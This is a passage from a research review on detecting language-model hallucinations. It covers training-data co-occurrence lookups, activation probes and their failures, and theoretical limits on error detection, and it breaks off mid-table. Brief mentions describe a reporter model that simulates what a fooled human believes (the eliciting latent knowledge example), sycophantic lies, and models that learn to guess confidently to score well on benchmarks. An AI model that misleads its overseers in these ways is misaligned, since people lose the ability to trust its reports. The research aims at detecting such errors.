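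Min, Zhang and colleagues had a language model mark the false sentences in 200 wrong answers each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The pair check flagged 95 of 183 false sentences on HotpotQA (52%) and 95 of 202 on 2WikiMultihopQA (47%). Of the false sentences it missed, 68% and 59% respectively paired real names in the wrong relation. Adding the relation check raised detection to 81% and 77%, but the system then retrieved documents 39% to 51% more often. The researchers don't report how many correct sentences either check flagged, and they don't separate errors that the model repeats in every sample from those that vary.

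Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, checked 700 sentences by hand and compared the results with counts of how often each sentence's subject and object appear together. Of the sentences with a count of zero, 24% were correct, so about a quarter of the warnings from a zero count would be false alarms. Of those with a count of 20 or more, 81% were correct, and a check for zero counts would miss the 19% that were wrong.

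Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, sort errors by what the training data contains:

- **Type A:** the correct fact is in the data, but the model still gets it wrong.
- **Type B:** the data contains the false claim, or the model takes a fact out of context.
- **Type C:** the data contains neither the correct fact nor the false one.

A lookup works best on Type C errors and misses most Type B errors. For example, models sometimes write code that imports software packages that don't exist in the public index. Ravichander and colleagues found that the names of these packages often appear in the training data. One likely reason is that programmers import their own private files under such names. A lookup may or may not catch a Type A error. Models often named the wrong college for US senators when the right one was in the data, and a lookup would miss such an error if the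 senator and the wrong college appear together for some other reason.

### Models that prefer frequent pairings

Kang and Choi argue that wrong-relation errors are a systematic result of how models learn. They tested GPT-J and three smaller models on facts from 41 relations, such as birthplace and capital city, and counted how many documents in the Pile mention each subject together with each possible answer.

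How often an answer appears with the subject in the training data is a good guide to many facts. When the candidates were limited to answers that fit the relation, always choosing the most frequent one was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J. But in 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct one did. For example, it gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London, which appears with his name in 246 documents, when the correct answer was Detroit, which appears with it in 19.

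The share was much higher for rare facts. When fewer than about one in 64 of a subject's documents mentioned the correct answer, the model's wrong answer had the higher count 95% of the time. This is partly arithmetic, because almost any other answer would have a higher count than one that barely appears. The cases where a quarter to a half of the subject's documents mentioned the correct answer are better evidence, and there the wrong answer still had the higher count 42% of the time.

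The correlation persisted in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although Kang and Choi had to use the Pile as a stand-in for the models' training data. Extra training on the facts improved accuracy but didn't remove the bias. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu likewise found that models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact that connects them.

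An experiment by Tong and colleagues provides more direct evidence that frequency causes the errors, which correlations like these can't show. They trained three models further on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people, and varied how often the text linked a shared fact to one person rather than the other. The more unequal the exposure, the more the models favoured the person linked to the fact more often. The preference score rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2.

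A lookup is therefore weakest on errors that come from strong associations. A model can make these errors confidently, and some critics of probes say that activations fail to reveal them too. For example, hydrogen gas appears near hydrochloric acid in many chemistry lessons, so checking whether the two appear together would almost certainly miss Llama's confident error about the acid.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether hallucinations can be detected by counting how often short word sequences from the question and answer appear in the training data. They used the RedPajama models, whose 1.3-trillion-token training corpus is public. Counts for the question had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on open questions. Very common answers were often wrong, so a higher count didn't always mean that an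 answer was more likely to be right.

Adding counts to the answer's log-probability helped a little. On balanced sets of right and wrong answers, the accuracy of a small decision tree rose from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA. The apparent gain on Natural Questions was much larger, from 58.8% to 72.7%, but a single threshold on log-probability had already reached 64.2%, and the results varied widely between runs. These counts measure how familiar the wording is. The pair check in QuCo-RAG is more specific, which may explain why it is more useful.

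Fan and colleagues use counts to train models instead. Their system, CorVer, gives a small reward for a sentence if its subject and object often appear together and a penalty if they never do. It also gives a separate reward for correct final answers. CorVer improved accuracy for all six models on all five benchmarks. However, the count ignores how the subject and object are related, so it could reward the habit that Kang and Choi describe. Fan and colleagues found some signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B, where familiar background knowledge sometimes drew the model away from the fact in the question.

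### Support that exact matching misses

A zero count can also mean that the fact appears in the corpus in other words. If an answer contains "NYC" and the corpus uses "New York City", the pair check may find nothing. Min, Zhang and colleagues accept these false alarms because an unnecessary search does little harm. False alarms do more harm if they lead the system to withhold the answer or warn the user.

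Longer phrases are harder to match. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted how often sentences from famous novels appear in training corpora and found that even a curly quotation mark or a different line break prevents a match. A 140-word paragraph typically returned zero matches, although the corpora contain many copies of the books. A broken connection to the index can also look like a count of zero, so Nik Khah begins every batch of queries with a sentence known to be in the corpus.

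*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method at ranking the true source highly. Each new name splits the text into short pieces that many documents share.

Newer tools address some of these problems. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) indexes raw text instead of tokens, which allows more flexible queries, and its index is smaller than the corpus. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches trillion-token corpora for approximate matches. Looser matching should reduce false alarms, but it could also find apparent support for more false claims.

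Some true answers don't appear in any single document. A model might work out from two separate biographies that one director was born before another, even if no page mentions both people. QuCo-RAG partly avoids this problem by telling the model to write one fact per sentence, so that it can check each step. Its extraction model ignores concluding sentences such as "Thus, Kumbasaram came out first". That prevents false alarms on correct conclusions, but the check can't catch the error when a model gets both dates right and then compares them wrongly.

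A corpus also has a cut-off date, so one from 2024 can't support a claim about a sports result in 2025, even if the model learned the result from a search or a later update.

### Proxies for closed corpora

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to use another corpus as a proxy. QuCo-RAG used OLMo-2's corpus for Llama, Qwen and GPT models and still beat every alternative. Averaged over the results above, its lead over the best alternative was 8.4 points for the OLMo-2 models and 6.5 for the others. Min, Zhang and colleagues attribute the proxy's success to the large overlap between web-scale corpora, which all draw on sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

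The overlap between training corpora may be smaller than it seems. Nik Khah compared the counts of 747 sentences from six novels in OLMo-2's corpus and the Pile, and found a rank correlation of only 0.15. Counts of names of people and places probably agree better than counts of exact sentences, but the study didn't include them. Another proxy for training frequency is the number of web pages that mention a fact. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) found that accuracy on the identifiers of biological concepts rose with this number for Pythia-12B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5, but not for GPT-4.

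It may also be possible to estimate counts from the model's internal representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) used them to predict how often an object appeared in the training data. But its predictions of how often a subject and object appeared together, which a pair check needs, were barely better than a simple baseline.

QuCo-RAG also works with proxy corpora, which leaves it unclear why lookups work. If the count matters because it reflects what the model learned, the model's own corpus should be clearly better than any other. If it matters because large collections of web text tend to mention true pairs together, any comparable corpus would do. The lookup would then be a form of search that takes little compute and has the same weakness for popular falsehoods. Fan and colleagues' results fit the second explanation, since they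 counted pairs in Wikipedia for every model they trained. A direct test would check the same OLMo-2 errors against the model's own corpus and against an equally large one it was not trained on.

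## Whether activations track truth or recall

Counting how often two names appear together can't catch a wrong answer that comes from a strong association, such as the claim that Google owns Bell Labs. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) argue that probes, which read the model's activations, mostly don't do better. They claim that activations reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, and a model can do that and still be wrong.

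Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The right answer is Honolulu, but Obama taught law and entered politics in Chicago, so a great deal of text mentions the two together. The same association gives the right answer to a question about where Obama taught law. If both answers come from the same process, a probe that reads the process has little to separate them by. (The paper's own example of a correct answer is that Obama *studied* in Chicago, which is also false.)

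### Sorting errors by their reliance on the subject

Cheang and colleagues call an error like "Chicago" an *associated hallucination*. An *unassociated hallucination* is a guess that owes little to the subject, such as "Portland" for the birthplace of an obscure Brenda Johnston. They sorted the errors of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 into these groups as follows:

1. Take facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and turn each into an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The facts cover fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, so the Obama example is only an illustration.
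2. Let the model complete the sentence with greedy generation, and grade the answer against the database.
3. Run the sentence again with attention from the person's name blocked, so that later tokens can't draw on the name.
4. Measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token shift between the two runs.

The measure of the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the normal distribution, *Q* the one with the name blocked and *M* their average, it is

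$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\ln\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without access to the subject's name is zero when the distributions are identical and at most ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose "Chicago" has a probability of 0.9 when the model can use Obama's name and 0.1 when it can't. If we treat all other cities as one alternative, the divergence is 0.37. If "Portland" falls only from 0.12 to 0.10 when the model can't use Johnston's name, the divergence is about 0.0005.

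An error counts as an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for the model's correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. The share for Mistral was 14%.

This threshold is strict, because many correct answers fall below the average for correct answers. An error that relies on the name slightly less than the average correct answer does is classed as unassociated. A lower threshold would put more errors in the associated group and probably make that group easier to detect.

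Associated errors are mostly about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects of LLaMA's answers into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most-viewed group, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so about 29% of the errors were associated. Users who ask mainly about famous people would therefore see a higher share of associated errors than the overall 16%.

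### Detecting the two kinds of error

At the name's tokens, LLaMA's activations were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, and up to about 5% smaller for unassociated errors. The difference grew at the last token, where the model produces its answer. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between activations was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues explain that each familiar name pushes the activations in its own direction, while in unassociated errors, where the model is guessing, they stay close to what the sentence template produces. Unassociated errors therefore form a cluster that a probe can find, but associated errors form no such cluster.

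To measure the effect on detection, they trained separate probes for each kind of error, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five random splits. The last row comes from a smaller test with five samples per question.

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
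| Probe on the name's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

For LLaMA, the detectors in the first five rows score 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated ones. At the highest threshold Cheang and colleagues tried, the last-token probe caught 43% of associated errors while flagging 23% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, it caught 84% while flagging under 4% of correct answers.

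They also trained LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that produced such errors, but only 28% of those that produced associated errors. That was slightly less than the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors instead, it refused 33% of new questions that produced such errors.

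Some of this follows from how Cheang and colleagues chose the errors. As they acknowledge, an associated hallucination relies on the name more than an average correct answer does, so its attention pattern was bound to look like that of a correct answer. The selection probably also favours confident answers, since blocking the name shifts a concentrated distribution more than a spread-out one. This would help explain why answer probability does no better than chance.

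The weak probe scores are better evidence, because the probes trained on 1,000 labelled associated errors and still reached only 0.69. Cheang and colleagues also disturbed the activations at the name and at the last token, which they hadn't used for sorting, and found that both mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers.

Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern without blocking attention. In questions about scientists, they neutralised one keyword at a time and measured how far the model's preference between two candidate answers moved. The average shift was 0.453 on a log-probability scale for wrong answers and 0.500 for right ones, so both involved strong associations. Two keywords favoured opposite answers slightly more often when the model was wrong (19.3% of pairs) than when it was right (13.7%). A detector might therefore do better by looking for competing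 associations than by measuring the strength of a single one.

### Earlier doubts about probes

Well before this, researchers questioned what probes measure. Probes often judge statements more accurately than the model's own output, which led some to infer that models "know" the truth and output something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older models, with three sets of two-option questions. For each question, it compared a linear probe with the probabilities the model gave the two answers.

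The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers on all three datasets. With GPT-J, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 62.5% on BoolQ, from 84.1% to 88.6% on SciQ and from 50.4% to 71.0% on CREAK. But much of the advantage came from better *calibration* on uncertain questions. When a calibrated probe gives answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are. On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe was rarely confident of the right answer when the model was confident of the wrong one. Such cases were more common on CREAK, but so were errors by the probe. The model's own answers on CREAK were also no better than guessing, possibly because of a poor prompt.

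A probe can help detect errors even when it can't identify the right answer. If a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.95 and a probe gives it 0.5, the difference is a useful warning. But many correct answers also get 0.5, so an operator with a strict limit on false alarms couldn't act on it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that high detection scores from activations don't show that activations add anything unless researchers compare them with a baseline that combines several signals from the output.

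Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no lie detector for language models* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), tested whether probes generalise. Following Azaria and Mitchell, they trained probes on LLaMA-30B's activations for true and false statements, leaving out one subject at a time. On scientific facts, a probe on the last layer was right 82.6% of the time. When they negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%. Adding the original facts and a different set of negated statements to the training data raised it only to 52.6%.

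They had no more success with *contrast-consistent search*, which trains a probe *p* without labels. It takes pairs made of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and minimises

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The probabilities a probe assigns to a statement and its negation should add up to one, and one of them should be near zero. A probe can satisfy both conditions by scoring every plain statement near 1 and every negated one near 0, whether or not the statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann's last-layer probe did almost exactly this, with average scores of 0.968 and 0.035, and its accuracy was 55%.

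They argue more broadly that a probe learns any property that matches its labels, such as "true and commonly believed" or "asserted in textbooks". Cheang and colleagues' finding can be read as an example. A probe that had learned whether a city is associated with a person would do well on most questions about birthplaces but would wrongly accept "Chicago" for Obama.

### Later replies

Poor results on reworded statements could come from the probe rather than the model. To check, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained and tested new probes on altered text. They added typos, negated statements, scrambled the word order, and translated the text into French and Spanish. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true or false statements. Scores fell as the text became less like the model's training data, and this happened in all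 four model families tested. Since the probes had been trained on the same kind of text, true and false statements had become harder to separate in the model's activations.

Some failures with negation can be fixed, though. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models propose an answer and then asked them, "Is the proposed answer correct?" A probe on the activations just before the reply reached an AUROC of 0.815, but the same probe fell to 0.650 when they changed "correct" to "incorrect".

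Jang and colleagues suspected that the activations mixed the model's judgement with instructions about how to express it. They gave a model the same input under different instructions, took the differences between the activations, and found that a few directions, typically eight, accounted for most of the change. If the columns of **E** are those directions and **w** is the probe's weights, the corrected probe is

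$$\mathbf{w}' = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{E}\mathbf{E}^\top)\,\mathbf{w}$$

Removing the part of the probe that responds to the instructions raised the AUROC on the negated question to 0.802. This only partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, who negated the statement rather than the question about it. The corrected probe also recovers the model's judgement of an answer, so it won't reveal the error if the model wrongly judges "Chicago" to be correct.

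Models usually endorse right answers and reject wrong ones, so it is unclear whether most probes track correctness or the model's own judgement. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the two. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, chose one right and one wrong, and asked the model whether it believed each. The useful cases are wrong answers that the model endorses and right answers that it rejects, where judgement and correctness differ.

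The simplest probe direction is the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. Lu computed it on mathematics problems and tested it on questions about film actors, then did the reverse, with four models. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87, the opposite of what it would do if it tracked truth.

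Lu then tried to isolate correctness by comparing answers with the same verdict. If μ is an average activation, C and W stand for correct and wrong, and E and R for endorsed and rejected, the direction is

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{truth}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{CE} - \mu_{WE}) + (\mu_{CR} - \mu_{WR})\big]$$

Even this direction scored 0.17 to 0.44 at picking out the right answers in the other subject. The matching direction for the model's verdict scored 0.57 to 0.93 at picking out the answers the model endorsed. This is discouraging for detecting confident errors, which a model would presumably endorse. However, Lu kept only questions with at least one right answer among the eight samples, so the test excluded errors that repeat every time. Lu also used only differences between averages, and a more flexible probe trained for the task might do better.

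A probe can fail to transfer because of the examples it was trained on, even when a usable general signal exists. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. The probes worked across all five but scored only about 0.55 on *sycophantic lies*, in which a model drops its earlier answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on every kind of example at once did well on all of them. Sycophantic lies resemble known-answer errors more than associated ones, though, since the model had given a different answer before the user stated a view.

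*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a probe's success depends on the particular model. It used either a model's own activations or another model's to predict whether the first model would answer a question correctly. Overall, the other model's activations worked about as well. The two sets of activations contain much the same information about which questions are hard, and pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions.

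Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness about 5% better than the other model's activations did, but they had no advantage in mathematics. The advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, which the researchers link to the retrieval of memories specific to the model. This suggests that activations contain a modest amount of private information about an answer, which seems to concern recall.

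### How the favourable results fit

These findings are compatible with good probe scores on ordinary errors. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that a linear probe can separate true from hallucinated answers in three models on four datasets. If most errors in such datasets are guesses, a probe can do well by detecting missing recall. A single probe that scored 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones would score 0.89 overall if the two kinds occurred in the same proportions as in LLaMA.

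The harder case is Tan and colleagues' probe, which reached 0.79 on SciQ errors that repeated in every sample. But repeated errors and associated errors overlap only partly. A model can repeat a stereotyped guess about someone it has learned little about, and the AUROC of 0.62 for agreement among samples suggests that some associated errors vary between samples.

Simhi and colleagues tested their probes only on known-answer errors. Cheang and colleagues didn't check whether their models would give the right answer under another wording, so an error like "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace could be a slip by a model that usually answers "Honolulu", or it could be the only answer the model ever gives.

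Kim and colleagues found that detectors based on internal states did better on persistent errors than on errors that some rewording corrects. A possible explanation is that many persistent errors are guesses about things the model never learned, since the result would be surprising if they were firmly held beliefs. This remains uncertain because the study didn't sort errors by association.

Training data explains part of the disagreement. Errors in their natural proportions include about five guesses, or unassociated errors, for every associated one, so a probe trained on them will mostly learn to spot guesses. Tan and colleagues trained on repeated errors alone, and Simhi and colleagues gave extra weight to high-certainty errors. However, Cheang and colleagues also trained on associated errors, so training on the wrong errors can't explain their low scores. Mixing the two kinds didn't help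 either. In LLaMA, it lowered the detection score for unassociated errors from about 0.9 to 0.8.

Their probes may have read the wrong layers or token positions. The probes on the name and on attention to it use information from before the model answers. The last-token probe read the final layer, but the 2026 study of quantized models found that the best layers for Llama and Mistral were between the 13th and 18th of 32. Jang and colleagues' probe improved from 0.741 to 0.812 once the model had read a question asking it to judge its answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also found that, for popular subjects, the signal of correctness depends on information flowing from the question to the answer. Associated errors are mostly about popular subjects, so a probe placed after the answer might catch more of them.

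Scores can also fall when the data change. Simhi and colleagues' probes transferred well between prompts, but Tan and colleagues' probe did worse when they trained it on another dataset. Cheang and colleagues used the same four relations for training and testing, so even their 0.69 may be too high for questions about other relations, such as a person's employer.

On present evidence, ordinary probes probably detect weak recall more than falsehood. Tests on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and four kinds of fact aren't enough to show that no probe can do better.

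### An experiment to settle it

Researchers could settle much of this by training probes on associated hallucinations and testing them on relations and subjects that the probes have never seen:

1. Collect associated errors and correct answers for several models and many relations, including birthplaces, employers and places of study.
2. Match each error with a correct answer that has a similar probability and shifts by a similar amount when the name is blocked. A probe then can't succeed by measuring certainty or the strength of recall.
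3. Train on some relations and some people, and choose the layer and token on a separate validation set. Test on the remaining relations and people.
4. Repeat the training with another model's activations for the same text, and with signals from the first model's output.

The hardest test items would use the same pair of names in a correct answer and a wrong one. For example, "Chicago" is correct for where Obama taught law and wrong for where he was born, so a probe that only detects whether the city is associated with the person would give both answers the same score. The test set should also have more than 200 errors and 200 correct answers, because that size leaves a margin of about ±0.05 around an AUROC of 0.69. A thousand of each would reduce the margin to about ±0.02.

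If the probes scored around 0.8 on unseen relations, activations would contain information about truth beyond recall, and Cheang and colleagues' low scores would be due to their choice of probes. If the probes scored high on familiar relations but close to 0.5 on unseen ones, they would have learned patterns specific to the relations in their training data. If another model's activations worked equally well, the useful information would come from the text, and an operator could get it without access to the first model's activations.

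## Limits on detecting an error the model believes

Even a probe that read a model's beliefs perfectly would label as true any falsehood the model believes. It would catch a model that answers "hydrogen gas" while its activations favour hydrogen chloride. It would miss the error of a model that believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and says so, because the answer matches the belief.

A detector may be able to expose a sincere false belief from a model's internals, because it doesn't have to read the model's beliefs to do so. But a stricter limit applies to any detector that has access only to the model, the question and the answer.

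### The best that reading beliefs could do

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond. A *predictor* model takes a plan of action and predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans involve tampering with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that picture, the predictor must have inferred that the picture is false, so its internal state contains information that the picture lacks.

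They propose training a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's own conclusions into words, while a *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only where people are fooled, so training may produce the human simulator instead of the direct translator.

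The direct translator is the best outcome, but it can only report the predictor's conclusions. If the predictor wrongly concludes that the thief left empty-handed, the translator will answer that the diamond is safe.

Reading a model's internal activations is still useful when they encode the right answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer anyway.

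In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs. For each false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents consistent with it, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then trained a probe on true and false general-knowledge statements and applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probe classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

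Most of the implanted beliefs also survived a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. In a similar test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference.

The probe also failed when a system prompt asserted the false claim, although the model often dropped such claims when challenged. The probe therefore can't distinguish a firm belief from a claim the model has temporarily adopted.

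### Identical evidence, different facts

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, compare two possible worlds in which a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion in the world where the study exists and decline in the world where it doesn't. A model that sees only the question behaves the same way in either world, so it can't respond correctly more than half the time in both.

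They prove their results for supervisors who see only text, but the same reasoning applies to a detector with full access to the model. Suppose a biographical dictionary gives 1871 as a minor poet's birth year, and every web page copies it. The parish register, which nobody has put online, might also say 1871, or it might say 1877 and the dictionary contain a misprint. The training text is the same in both cases, so training with the same random seed produces the same weights, activations and answer. A detector that sees only these gives the same verdict in both cases, and is wrong in one of them.

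To turn this into a bound, let *z* stand for everything the detector can see and η for the probability, given *z*, that the answer is wrong. Suppose the detector flags the answer with probability *a*. Flagging is a mistake if the answer is right, and passing it is a mistake if the answer is wrong. The probability of a mistaken verdict is therefore

$$a\,(1-\eta) + (1-a)\,\eta \;\ge\; \min(\eta,\,1-\eta)$$

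The left side is a weighted average of 1 − η and η, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Averaging over all answers gives a lower limit on the detector's overall error rate, which statisticians call the *Bayes error*:

$$\text{error rate} \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\eta(z),\,1-\eta(z))\big]$$

If 8% of such dictionary entries contain a misprint, η is 0.08. A detector that passes every entry is wrong 8% of the time, and one that flags every entry is wrong 92% of the time. No detector with the same information can have an error rate below 8%. If such a detector flags a tenth of the correct entries, it will on average flag a tenth of the misprints too, so its AUROC on these answers is 0.5.

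Because *z* includes the model's weights, it determines everything anyone can compute by running the model. More samples, follow-up questions, probes and gradients all draw on the same evidence, and combining them doesn't lower the bound. Mason and Anand prove a related result, that adding any number of judges to a chain doesn't help when each sees only what the previous one passes on. Outside evidence can help only if it differs between the two worlds, as the parish register does.

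### How much the bound rules out

Under the bound, a good detector is possible whenever η is close to 0 or 1 for most answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and a detector can sort them by how strongly the model's internal state supports each one.

| Internal support | Answers | Wrong answers | η | Best verdict | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 600 | 12 | 0.02 | Pass | 12 |
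| Moderate | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | Pass | 60 |
| Weak | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | Flag | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 142 | | | 102 |

No detector with this information can have an error rate below 10.2%. Flagging only the weak group catches 70 of the 142 errors (49%), with false alarms on 30 of the 858 correct answers (3.5%). Flagging the moderate group as well raises recall to 92% and the false-alarm rate to 31%. Catching the last 12 errors would require flagging every answer.

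Some of the 70 errors in the weak group could be sincere false beliefs. The detector flags them without needing any sign that the model doubts them, because answers with weak support are usually wrong. It estimates how reliable a belief is rather than reading the belief itself. Gradient sensitivity and the features for unfamiliar names are also attempts to estimate reliability.

Mason and Anand's experiment shows how an extra signal can help. They asked four small models 200 questions, half of which had no answer because they concerned things such as invented people or future events. The models' stated confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, while the entropy of the next-token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.757. On citations the entropy signal reversed, because the models were more certain of invented references than of real ones. The citation result is a counterexample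 to their argument that standard training can't produce a model with low entropy and wrong answers. Llama's answer of hydrogen gas, which had a probability of 0.98, is another counterexample.

The two-worlds argument also requires that both worlds produce the same training text. That is plausible for a poet's birth year, but not for whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. If it were visible, astronauts' accounts and measurements of human eyesight would be different, and so would a model that learned from them. Facts that a model has learned can conflict with the myth. In that case η may be high, and the bound does not rule out a detector that can find and combine those facts.

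### Why some errors have weaker support

Whether reliability can be estimated from inside depends on how the error got into the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, produces errors even if the text contains none. Their proof uses the model as a judge of whether statements are valid. The test consists half of valid statements and half of random errors, and the model accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If |*V*| is the number of valid statements, then

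$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err<sub>judge</sub> is the model's error rate on the test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining. When errors greatly outnumber valid statements, a model that misjudges 10% of the test must generate errors at least about 20% of the time.

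Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell whether a date is correct unless it has learned that person's birthday. In a simplified setting with only such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the data. If that share is 20% of 100 million examples, each person has 364 possible wrong dates and the model is perfectly calibrated, the exact formula gives a minimum error rate of 18%.

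Errors of this kind usually have weak support and often vary between samples. The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday.

Later training can make such guesses sound certain. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always scores higher on average. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answered nearly every question, but it got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. A model trained to do well on these benchmarks may stop expressing doubt while its internal support for the answer remains weak. This would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that models expressed uncertainty in place of most apparently persistent errors once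 "I don't know" was an option.

The theorems don't cover false beliefs learned from false text, because they assume error-free training data. The preprint mentions copied falsehoods only as "garbage in, garbage out". The theorem also defines calibration relative to the training text. If half the documents that give a poet's birth year have the wrong one, a well-calibrated model gives the wrong year half the probability.

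### Falsehoods with as much support as facts

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models favour correct answers when true and false ones appear equally often. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and one wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in the other each type of problem had a single false rule that produced all its wrong solutions.

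The outcome measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-generating method could have produced, not just the one in the training text. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in the largest of these models (86 million parameters) and below 50% in the three smaller ones. With consistent false rules, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. It was below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, so the models showed no real preference for either kind of solution.

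This is the clearest evidence here that a false belief can have as much support as a true one. A mistake that takes a different form each time gets less probability than the truth, but one that follows a consistent rule may not. In one exception, a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution left the correct version with 55.6% at the largest model size, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The models are also tiny and trained on mathematics, and the study measures which answer they favour, not whether a probe could distinguish true answers from false ones.

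Together with the two-worlds bound, these results suggest what a detector with access only to the model can hope for:

| Source of the wrong answer | Likely support inside the model | Prospects for the detector |
|---|---|---|
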